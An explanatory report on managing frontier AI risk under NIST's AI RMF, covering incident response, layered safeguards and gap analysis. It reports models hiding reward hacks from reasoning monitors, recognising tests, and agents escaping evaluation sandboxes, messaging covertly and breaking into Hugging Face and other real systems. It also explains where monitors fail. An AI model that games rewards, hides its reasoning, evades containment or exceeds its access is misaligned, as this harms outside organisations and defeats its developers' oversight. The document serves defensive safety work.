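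In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The reasoning remained useful, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its reward hacks at the end. Google now avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

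Google could see the problem because it had measured the solutions as well as the reasoning. Other developers can do the same by measuring each important risk in two ways that are likely to fail differently. When the two disagree, the developer should first suspect that the more reassuring measurement is wrong.

Models that can recognise tests need a similar check. thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier Gemini models, though it is unclear how much this affects its results. Measure 2.3, on realistic test conditions, is harder to meet for such a model because the model may behave well in tests but differently in deployment.

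Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A follow-on assessment planned for early 2027 would also cover how the results inform release decisions, thezvi reports.

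## Manage: deciding, responding and recovering

Under Manage, a developer acts on what it has mapped and measured. The function's 13 outcomes cover deciding what to do about each risk (Manage 1), preparing for failures (Manage 2), handling risks from other companies (Manage 3), and monitoring and communication (Manage 4). Most of these outcomes became practical questions in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

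### Whether to proceed

Under Manage 1.1, a developer determines whether a system achieves its purposes and whether its development or deployment should proceed. A model can achieve its purposes and still be too dangerous to release. NIST expects a first go/no-go decision after Map, so in Manage the developer uses test results to confirm or reverse that decision. Because Manage 1.1 covers development as well as deployment, a frontier developer should make the decision several times for each model, including before a large training run and before staff use the model internally.

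As with an uplift study, the developer should decide in advance how it will respond to each possible result. By the time the results arrive, it has paid for the training run and may have promised customers a release date. The results are often ambiguous, and a team under that pressure can find a reason to discount almost any of them. A prior agreement still leaves room for judgement, but a team that departs from it has to do so openly.

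The most useful part of the agreement is the default for unclear results. Suppose a company plans to release a model if it scores below a threshold on a test of how much it helps with cyberattacks. The test software fails on a fifth of the questions, and the score on the rest is just under the threshold. Without a default, the release team can argue that nothing shows the model is dangerous. If an incomplete test counts as a failed one, the team has to finish the test or add safeguards. The rule may turn out to be wrong, so someone outside the project should be able to change it and record why.

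Automated monitors at Anthropic flagged faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises), but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Responding to a risk and recording what remains

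Under Manage 1.2, a developer ranks risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. The last criterion is practical, but a serious risk can be ranked low because nobody knows how to reduce it, even though such a risk may be a reason to stop.

NIST lists four possible responses to a risk under Manage 1.3. A developer worried that criminals will use its model to write malware could mitigate the risk by blocking such requests, or avoid it by not releasing the model. It could also transfer some of the risk through insurance or contracts, or accept the risk and release the model. Transferring a catastrophic risk is the weakest response, because insurance pays for damage without preventing it. Accepting a risk is legitimate if it is within the company's tolerance and a named person agrees to it, preferably with a date for reviewing the decision.

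Manage 1.4 calls for a record of the remaining risk to end users and to "downstream acquirers", such as a company that builds a hospital assistant on the model. NIST defines this residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. Read literally, that definition could leave out a risk the developer has only partly mitigated, so the developer should also record how much risk remains after each safeguard. The record should include risks to outsiders too. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, was neither an acquirer nor an end user of the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

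### Correcting a model or switching it off

Manage 2.1 and 2.2 cover resources, alternatives that don't use AI, and keeping deployed systems useful. Manage 2.3 and 2.4 matter more in an emergency. Manage 2.3 covers the response to a previously unknown risk. A procedure can't describe such a risk in advance, but it can specify who decides, how to reach them at night, what evidence to keep and what to suspend in the meantime. Under Manage 2.4, the developer needs a way to replace, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and staff have to understand who is responsible for doing so.

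*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023) describes corrections developers can make when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. They can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable a feature, prohibit a type of use or, most bluntly, withdraw the model altogether. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to keep control of access, prepare a team to make these corrections and tell customers in advance that they might happen.

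Developers have since used corrections from both ends of this range. Anthropic has banned individual accounts for malicious cyber activity. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering. This was relatively easy because OpenAI could return users to the previous version. Withdrawing a model would be much harder if hospitals depended on it and had no replacement, so developers should plan a fallback in advance. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot apply any of these corrections to the copies other people hold.

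Developers can also correct problems during training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. It resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

### Other companies' models, and life after release

Manage 3.1 covers regular monitoring of third-party resources, and Manage 3.2 covers monitoring of pre-trained models that an organisation uses for development. The company with the hospital assistant has to notice when an update to the underlying model changes the assistant's answers. A frontier developer that uses another company's model to generate training data or grade its own model's work needs to monitor that model too, since its faults could spread to the developer's own model.

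Manage 4 covers what happens after release. Under Manage 4.1, the developer carries out a monitoring plan that includes user reports, appeals, incident response and retirement of the system. Manage 4.2 links improvements to regular contact with the people affected. Under Manage 4.3, the developer tells affected communities and others about incidents and errors, and follows a documented process for recovering from them.

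### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and relied on isolated virtual computers to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around that isolation, communicated without permission and broke into Hugging Face, largely to try to cheat on the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

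The incident was hard to follow because so many agents were involved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents obtained some private Hugging Face data, but the incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data.

OpenAI's technical report gives the dates on which the company noticed problems and acted:

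| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to a cyber evaluation; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders take the compromised service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
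| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and then the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had initially missed |

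On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked, and the responders found the right source and discovered that agents were using a message board. The failure came in the decision that followed. Colleagues had seen the message board twice, but the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know that it existed or that it mattered, so they restarted the evaluations without that information. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

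OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if the staff on duty had again let the run continue.

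The more important change is therefore that OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In June, by contrast, somebody had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller runs.

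The missed version on 29 July shows how much switching off a model depends on the inventory of systems (Govern 1.6), because a company can't deactivate a copy it has forgotten it is running.

Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour, but their review did not cover the company's investigation process or planned fixes.

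### The incidents Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All three happened in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet, and neither company had noticed.

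Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic responded quickly once it looked, but the earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions themselves.

In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

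Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly wrote that it believed its targets were simulated. After further experiments, the company concluded that Claude had pursued its task recklessly and tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It had not found signs of misalignment this severe in its tests before release.

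The first account of an incident has to come out quickly, before anyone fully understands what happened, so a developer should label the cause as provisional and publish corrections, as Anthropic did. The developer should also not base a restart on that first explanation. If Anthropic had only closed the internet connection, the models' own behaviour would have remained a problem.

### Other tests, and a late warning

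The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in late July, in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. It noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour. It stopped its agents much faster than OpenAI had stopped its own. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute identified 19 events, two involving an OpenAI model, and told the company on 3 August.

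Notification was slowest in an Australian case. In June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about health spending got around a restriction on a government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government heard nothing until 10 September. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* adds that OpenAI had known since August, according to the Australian government, and first wrote to a general email inbox. Even without a legal deadline, the delay is hard to reconcile with Manage 4.3. A developer should work out how to reach an affected organisation's security staff before there is an incident to report.

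### Did the AI RMF cover these tests?

Several outcomes applied to the incidents as NIST worded them:

| Outcome | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Manage 1.1: whether development should proceed | OpenAI's decision to resume evaluations on 7 July |
| Manage 2.3: responding to an unknown risk | Agents' unauthorised communication, first seen in May |
| Manage 2.4: power and responsibility to deactivate | The decision on 27 June to let the run continue |
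| Manage 3.1: third-party resources | The environments that Irregular built for Anthropic |
| Manage 4.3: telling those affected | Notices to Hugging Face, the Australian government and others |

The framework's outcomes do not clearly require monitoring before deployment. Manage 4.1 covers monitoring after deployment, and Measure 2.4 covers systems "in production". NIST also describes the benefits of the whole Manage function in terms of deployed systems. A developer that followed the wording closely could have had good plans for stopping a misbehaving agent during a test, even though no outcome clearly required it to watch for one.

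The framework's outcomes treat a test mainly as a source of evidence about risk and do little to address the possibility that the test itself will harm somebody. That was a smaller concern in 2023, when models were much less able to act on their own. A careful reader could still have applied the framework to the risks of testing, because it says elsewhere that risk management should continue throughout a system's life, and Measure 2.7 covers security.

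There is no evidence that the AI RMF's wording caused the incidents, but both companies had gaps in how they covered evaluations. OpenAI monitored many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the evaluations in question. Anthropic spent much of the spring strengthening its security and later acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

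A developer can close the gap by treating a model as deployed under Manage 4.1 and Measure 2.4 whenever it can use tools, including during training and testing. OpenAI now requires that the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use.

Anthropic has filled the gap under Manage 3 with practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, these tests have no internet access, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation. Testers confirm that the task is solvable, since agents often look for other routes when it isn't. They also tell the model what is out of bounds and run a live monitor that can end the test. Anthropic follows the same practices internally.

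### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are the two security agencies that worked with NIST's CAISSI. The practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Example |
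|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Agree on responses to defined scenarios and hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Define what each agent may do, and watch for departures |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment before restarting | Check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
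| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify organisations whose systems the agents used on the way to another target |

The practices apply to a "control incident", in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task or on human oversight. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company. Under this definition, OpenAI's agents had probably caused a control incident by late May, well before they reached Hugging Face.

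The word "implicit" matters for Anthropic's cases because Claude breached the obvious understanding that the exercise was confined to a simulation. It broke no written rule about scope, since Anthropic's prompts told it to attack a target without saying which systems were out of bounds.

The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A developer that counts near-misses can learn that a control is weak before anyone is harmed.

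When an attacker directs an agent's actions, for example by using prompt injection to make it steal files, the agencies count those actions as instructed and do not treat the attack as primarily a control incident. This distinction helps investigators find the cause, but responders may not know the cause for days, so they should be able to stop the agent before classifying the event.

Two of the practices extend parts of Manage to testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that senior leaders must be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts or resumes. This amounts to a go/no-go decision for the test itself. After an incident, the developer records its decision to restart and the remaining risk it has accepted, according to National Law Review. This record applies Manage 1.4 to testing.

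The recovery practice might have changed what OpenAI did on 7 July. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents found another within a day. The practice recommends replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would catch it, but a replay alone could have given false reassurance because it wouldn't test for new routes. It would have been more relevant to have people and AI systems look for new weaknesses in the controls, which the practices also include.

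Recovery also includes a practice specific to AI. After an incident during training, the developer should recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect next time, which a crude punishment could do. In the 2026 Google training run that Dragan and Popa described, a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and the model left a growing share of its reward hacks unmentioned.

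### Why the practices build on the CSF

The agencies linked individual practices to the CSF. They had to invent little structure because NIST's existing incident response guide, SP 800-61, was already based on the CSF. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes the current edition as a CSF profile for incident response teams. Raunak and Cihon (2026) note in *AI Incident Management* that the White House's AI Action Plan had also called for adding AI incident response to existing doctrine.

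The CSF also suits the problem better than the AI RMF. It has separate functions for detecting, responding and recovering, and doesn't limit them to released products. A company's security team probably already knows the CSF, and that team will often be the first to see an agent where it shouldn't be.

However, conventional incident response treats the computer system as the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent could make an unauthorised payment without breaking into anything. The advice to give agents clear instructions about the scope of their task, for example, has no CSF reference beside it. A developer that leaves these incidents entirely to its security team may lack people who can explain why the model acted as it did. At OpenAI, the signs spanned several specialisms, and the company is now specifying which safety, security and research teams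 must take part.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does include notifying victims, but an organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion depends on the developer to find and report it. In Anthropic's January case, that took until at least August. Faster notification therefore requires developers to review their test records routinely, not only after a competitor's disclosure.

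### NIST's plans for incident guidance

The October practices are mainly for training and evaluation, although companies that deploy agents can use them too. NIST's wider work began with a workshop on 14 May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. The resulting report, IR 8621, came out on 2 November. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

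Participants identified several gaps in ordinary incident response. Network monitoring may miss a change in a model's behaviour, and isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can access many connected services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists revoking an agent's credentials and monitoring in more detail among the areas that need attention.

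Better records would help investigators, but prompts and outputs can contain customers' private information. The October practices favour keeping extensive evidence, including model weights and the actions that controls blocked. A developer has to decide before an incident how long to keep such records and who may read them, or it may already have deleted them when they are needed.

NIST plans to update SP 800-61, possibly in two parts. According to MeriTalk, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B would be more useful to frontier developers, because a released model can give dangerous advice to thousands of people without a security breach. NIST is still considering Part B and has set no deadlines, so for now developers have to write their own procedures for these incidents.

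## Choosing priorities and layering independent safeguards

A developer cannot do everything under the four functions equally well. Three safeguards for each of the framework's 72 outcomes would come to 216, and every one would need an owner, money and regular testing. Ee and colleagues propose three steps for deciding where to concentrate the effort:

1. Adopt the full list of outcomes in the AI RMF or an equivalent framework. They call this "defense-in-breadth", and it makes the developer consider every kind of activity before investing heavily in a few.
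2. Select the subcategories that matter most for severe risks.
3. Give each of those several independent safeguards, so that the company never relies on one alone. This is defence in depth.

A company that skips the first step will tend to strengthen what it already does well. If it has a good red team, it may hire a second one while nobody is responsible for shutting down a model. The second step keeps the work manageable, but the company still needs at least one working control for each of the other outcomes.

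Sometimes the third step is impossible because good safeguards don't exist yet. Ee and colleagues say the developer may then need to invest in creating them and delay deployment until it can manage the risk. They also expect the layers to become stronger and more expensive as models become more dangerous.

### The Berkeley shortlist

For the second step, Ee and colleagues point developers to the Berkeley centre's guidance. Barrett and colleagues give high priority to 11 of the 72 subcategories:

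| Function | High-priority subcategories |
|---|---|
| Govern | 2.1 (who is responsible for what), 4.2 (documenting and reporting risks) |
| Map | 1.1 (foreseeable uses and misuses), 1.5 (risk tolerance), 5.1 (likelihood and size of impacts) |
| Measure | 1.1 (choice of tests), 3.2 (tracking risks that are hard to measure) |
| Manage | 1.1 (whether to proceed), 1.3 (responses to major risks), 2.3 (unknown risks), 2.4 (shutting systems down) |

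The selection fits the profile's purpose of helping developers of the largest models prevent harm to whole societies. Since catastrophes of this kind haven't happened, nobody can rank the outcomes by how many catastrophes each has prevented, and any shortlist has to rest on judgement. Barrett and colleagues want developers to check or update all the other steps whenever they decide whether to proceed (Manage 1.1), so the shortlist can serve as a checklist for that decision.

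The draft that Ee and colleagues used in October 2023 had the same 11 subcategories, although the Berkeley team has since changed some of the wording. Version 1.2 of the profile came out in 2026 and is cited in *Unmitigated?*, a study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) of what large companies disclose about AI risk. A developer starting now should take its shortlist from version 1.2.

The agent incidents of 2026 are a useful test of the version 1.1 list. Manage 2.3 and 2.4, which cover unknown risks and shutdown, applied directly to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. But the list omits the inventory of systems (Govern 1.6), and OpenAI initially missed one version of the model it was trying to shut down. The list also omits security (Measure 2.7), third-party resources (Manage 3.1) and monitoring (Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.1), each of which mattered in at least one incident.

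Barrett and colleagues present the shortlist as a minimum, so a developer can add to it. One way to choose additions is to ask which of the other 61 outcomes, if missed, would undermine several shortlisted ones. The inventory is a good candidate because testing, monitoring and shutdown all depend on it.

### Three principles from nuclear safety

On 23 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation process. It had four safety mechanisms, but this single accident defeated three of them. The fall disengaged one, and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective. The last one, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

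Nuclear power stations are where engineers have developed defence in depth most fully. A group convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels, which run from preventing small deviations, through preventing damage to the reactor core, to limiting the consequences of an accident. Other agencies use as few as two levels. Ee and colleagues take three principles from the industry:

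- **Independence.** One event should not be able to disable several layers.
- **Diversity.** The layers should work in different ways. A plant might have one pump that runs on steam and another with an electric motor, in case one design has a fault that nobody knows about.
- **Redundancy.** There should be backups, so that the failure of one part doesn't leave the plant unprotected.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had redundancy and some diversity. It could draw power from external lines, emergency generators and backup batteries. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami disabled the lines, the generators and several of the batteries at about the same time, which is an example of a common-cause failure. Ee and colleagues note that the owner should have waterproofed some of this equipment or moved it to higher ground. More batteries in the same place would probably have flooded too.

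The comparison with reactors has limits. A spare pump is useful because pumps often wear out at different times, but two copies of the same software filter will usually make the same mistake on the same request. Engineers can also estimate how often hardware fails much more easily than how often an AI safeguard does. AI systems can fail in many more ways than reactors, which come in a fairly small number of well-understood designs and whose accidents tend to follow a standard course, from meltdown to the release of radioactive material.

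Operators can normally put a reactor into a safe state by shutting it down. A developer can do the same with a model on its own computers, but not with a stolen copy. Attackers, unlike a tsunami, also search for weak points and tell each other what they find. For these reasons, Ee and colleagues keep the three principles but look to cybersecurity for the detailed methods.

### Layers in the search for misuses

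Ee and colleagues illustrate the third step with Map 1.1, on identifying a model's uses and misuses. They suggest the developer use several techniques to find risks, have independent teams do the work, and then have someone challenge the analysis.

Suppose a company plans to train an agent that orders supplies for laboratories and schedules experiments. One team works through two risk taxonomies and finds familiar dangers, such as fraud and leaks of unpublished research. Another uses the fishbone method, starting with the event "someone obtains a dangerous pathogen" and working backwards. It realises that a customer could have the agent split an order among suppliers so that none of them sees a suspicious combination. A third uses scenario analysis and describes a future in which laboratories let agents spend money without approval, so nobody notices an odd order for weeks.

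A fourth team receives the three lists and looks for flaws in them. It notices that every danger listed requires a person with bad intentions. None of the three teams considered that the agent might place a dangerous order by itself because that was the quickest way to finish an experiment. They missed this because they had all started from the same product briefing, which described the agent as a tool that only follows instructions.

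The company had three teams for redundancy and three techniques for diversity, but the shared briefing removed much of their independence. Such a briefing could also distort the estimate of missed risks described under Map, where two lists of 20 risks with five in common gave an estimated total of 80. If the briefing raised the overlap to ten, the estimated total would fall to 40, even though the actual number of risks had not changed.

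The company could instead give each team different source material and keep the lists separate until they are complete. At least one team should report to someone outside the product group. The company should also ask whether the teams all used the same AI model to suggest risks, because if they did, they may have received similar suggestions.

### How much risk three layers remove

The invented company in the example under Map can leave at most 2% of the risk that its model adds. Suppose it has three safeguards against misuse: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, a filter that checks requests and answers, and monitoring that leads to bans for suspicious users. Each fails against 10% of plots, meaning that the plotters eventually get past it, however many attempts they need.

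If the three safeguards fail independently, the chance that a plot gets past all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is 20 times lower than the company needs.

Now suppose some shared cause disables all three safeguards 2% of the time. During the other 98%, they fail independently as before. The share that gets through is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or 2.098%, so the company misses its target.

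The inputs are guesses, so a miss of 0.098 percentage points means little in itself. The more useful result is that the shared cause is responsible for about 95% of what gets through. Improving the individual layers therefore achieves almost nothing:

| Change to the three layers | Share of plots that get through |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.098% |
| Halve each layer's own failure rate, from 10% to 5% | 2.012% |
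| Add a fourth layer that the shared cause also disables | 2.010% |
| Halve the shared cause, from 2% to 1% | 1.099% |
| Add a fourth layer that the shared cause does not affect | 0.210% |

The fourth layer fails 10% of the time in both rows, but it reduces the total about 21 times as much if it doesn't depend on the shared cause. Two fully independent layers would let through only 1%, less than any number of layers that all fail together 2% of the time.

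Layers can also fail together without any technical connection, because some attackers are better than others. If skilled groups carry out 10% of plots and beat each of three safeguards 64% of the time, while everyone else beats each one 4% of the time, each safeguard fails against 10% of plots on average (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04). But the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.64³ + 0.9 × 0.04³, or about 2.6%, and nearly all of it comes from the skilled groups. A developer that tests its safeguards only against ordinary users would miss this.

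Testing each layer separately can't reveal a shared cause of failure. Testers have to attack the whole system and record which layers would have stopped each attack, even if an earlier layer blocked it first. This takes many tests, because even after 150 independent trials with no joint failure, the true rate of joint failure could be as high as about 2%, the rate that made the company miss its target.

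A fixed failure rate is a simplification, because once somebody publishes a method that gets past all three safeguards, most plotters can use it until the developer responds. Noticing and blocking such a method sooner can therefore matter as much as adding another filter.

### Which safeguards fail together

Developers who control all access to a model can choose from many safeguards. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper lists safety measures in the model, filters around it and monitoring of users. He thinks a developer that uses all of them can make a model very, though not perfectly, secure against consistent forms of misuse. He and his colleagues expect that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or a model whose weights are public.

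Casper's optimism about closed models is reasonable as long as attackers have to go through the developer's service and the layers don't share a serious weakness. Several causes could disable more than one at once:

| Shared cause | Safeguards that may fail together | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the weights | Filters, user monitoring, access limits, and refusals after further training | Removal of dangerous data before training; checks by firms that sell dangerous materials |
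| A user disguises a request, for example in code | Refusals, filters and automated monitoring that all read the same text | Identity checks for access to risky features |
| The company never identified the danger | Every safeguard designed from the same list of risks | Outside testers; a staff reporting channel; the ability to withdraw the model |
| The filter and monitor run on the model they check | Anything that depends on that model's judgement | A monitor based on a different model; human review of a sample |
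| One team dismisses the alerts | All monitoring that reports to that team | Automatic suspension until somebody else approves a restart |

Weight theft is the most serious of these because it can remove several layers permanently. Filters and user monitoring are part of the developer's service, so a thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids them. Refusals are part of the model, but further training can weaken them. Any calculation about misuse should therefore include the security of the weights, even if a different department is responsible for it. A developer that publishes its weights accepts the same loss from the start.

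The row on models checking themselves matters more as developers use AI for more of the monitoring. Having a copy of a model check its work is inexpensive, and the copy may be good at interpreting that work. But both may miss the same fault, and if training gave the model a goal its developer didn't intend, the copy may have that goal too. A weaker monitor from another model family may add more protection than a stronger one that misses the same faults as the first model.

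In OpenAI's July incident, the models' refusals had been reduced for the test and nobody was monitoring their written reasoning, so containing the agents depended mostly on the isolated computers. A developer that switches off a safeguard for a test should check which safeguards remain and add a temporary replacement, such as live monitoring by people who can stop the run.

Adding layers can also block more legitimate requests from ordinary users. If three independent filters each block 1% of these requests, together they block almost 3%. On a service that receives a million legitimate requests a day, that is nearly 30,000 refusals. Staff who receive too many false alarms may also start to ignore real ones. This is another reason to reserve the most layers for the shortlist.

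### The missing catalogue of controls

To choose layers, a developer has to know which safeguards exist. Ee and colleagues wanted a frontier AI equivalent of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity controls. It would help developers find safeguards and check whether their programmes were complete, and let outsiders compare companies. Several projects have begun to fill this gap since 2023.

A NIST control overlay selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) lists five proposed overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, teams of agents and AI developers. NIST called the project COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when it changed the name to match the government's new term for AI.

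The overlay for developers is the most relevant to frontier companies. NIST (2025) plans to link the SP 800-53 controls to its guidance on secure AI development and to a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, if resources allow. In October, the newest overlay text on the project's page was a January outline for predictive AI, in which NIST (2026) was still asking for comments on the basic structure. Frontier developers can use SP 800-53 itself to protect their computers, as Ee and colleagues advised in 2023, but they don't yet have a finished overlay of their own.

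*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) ranks outcomes and leaves the detailed controls to the overlays. It applies the outcomes of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The preliminary draft is for any organisation that has to deal with AI, whether or not it develops models. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and has renamed it the Cyber SI Profile. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists it as still under review.

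**MIT's database of safeguards** is the broadest of the collections and covers safety as well as security. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracts 831 safeguards from 13 existing frameworks and sorts 815 of them into four categories and 23 subcategories.

A frontier developer could directly use several of the examples in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, such as tracking model weights, removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model, setting conditions that pause deployment and treating each model update as a new deployment. Others, such as carbon offset programmes and appeals for users, apply to almost any company that works with AI. None of the 23 subcategories is specifically about containing agents during tests or managing teams of agents, although the examples mention containment and emergency shutdown.

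The number of entries is not evidence that the safeguards work. The MIT researchers collected safeguards from published proposals, and *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises them for not using real incidents instead. That study extends the MIT categories with measures that organisations took after AI systems failed. This is a better guide to what companies do under pressure, but it provides little evidence about catastrophes that haven't happened.

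Agents with the wrong goals have received little coverage. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes controls for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It does not cover agents that work as engineered but effectively pursue misaligned goals, or how to retire an agent. Large companies also rarely discuss misalignment publicly. Saeri and colleagues found that 15% of general-purpose AI developers in their sample acknowledged it as a risk, while 85% acknowledged discrimination. The sample contained only listed companies, so it left out several leading developers.

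The security of computers and model weights is the best covered part of the catalogue because developers can borrow much of it from ordinary cybersecurity. Safeguards against misuse are easy to find in the MIT database, but they are less detailed than the controls in SP 800-53. For agents that act against their developer's wishes, the October 2026 incident practices are more specific than most of these resources, but they cover only incidents during training and evaluation in depth. The financial sector, with its 230 controls organized under NIST's outcomes, has a more usable catalogue than the companies that build the most powerful models.

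A frontier developer therefore has to assemble its own list. It can start with SP 800-53 for computer security and use the Berkeley profile and the MIT database for the rest. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies link each safeguard to the risks it addresses, which would also show which shortlisted outcomes have only one layer.

The developer should add a column listing what would make each safeguard fail, because these resources group safeguards by use, outcome or type, not by cause of failure. The entries can be short, such as "weights stolen", "same monitoring model" or "night shift misses alert". If the same cause appears beside every safeguard for an outcome, the next safeguard the developer adds should be one that this cause can't disable.

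## Finding the gaps in a safety programme

A developer can test every safeguard on its list and still overlook work that nobody is doing. An analyst can look for that work with a gap analysis, comparing what a company does or promises with a framework's full list of outcomes to find those that no action or promise addresses. Ee and colleagues tried this on the voluntary commitments that seven leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023.

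### The procedure

The analyst first has to choose between promises and practice. Outsiders can usually analyse only what a company has published. The company can also analyse what its staff do, which is more useful, since a policy may omit good work or describe work that has lapsed. The steps are the same:

1. List the commitments. Write each one separately, with who has to act and by when, if the document specifies this. Leave out any that don't address risk. Ee and colleagues left out a promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.
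2. Assign each commitment to the subcategories it helps to achieve. NIST's outcomes are broad, so two people should do this separately and discuss their differences.
3. Count the subcategories and categories that have at least one commitment.
4. Read the empty cells. Perhaps nobody does the work, or somebody does it and the document omits it, or the outcome doesn't apply. Usually only the staff can say which.
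5. Check the filled cells for depth. Ask whether each has more than one safeguard, and whether the same event could disable them all.

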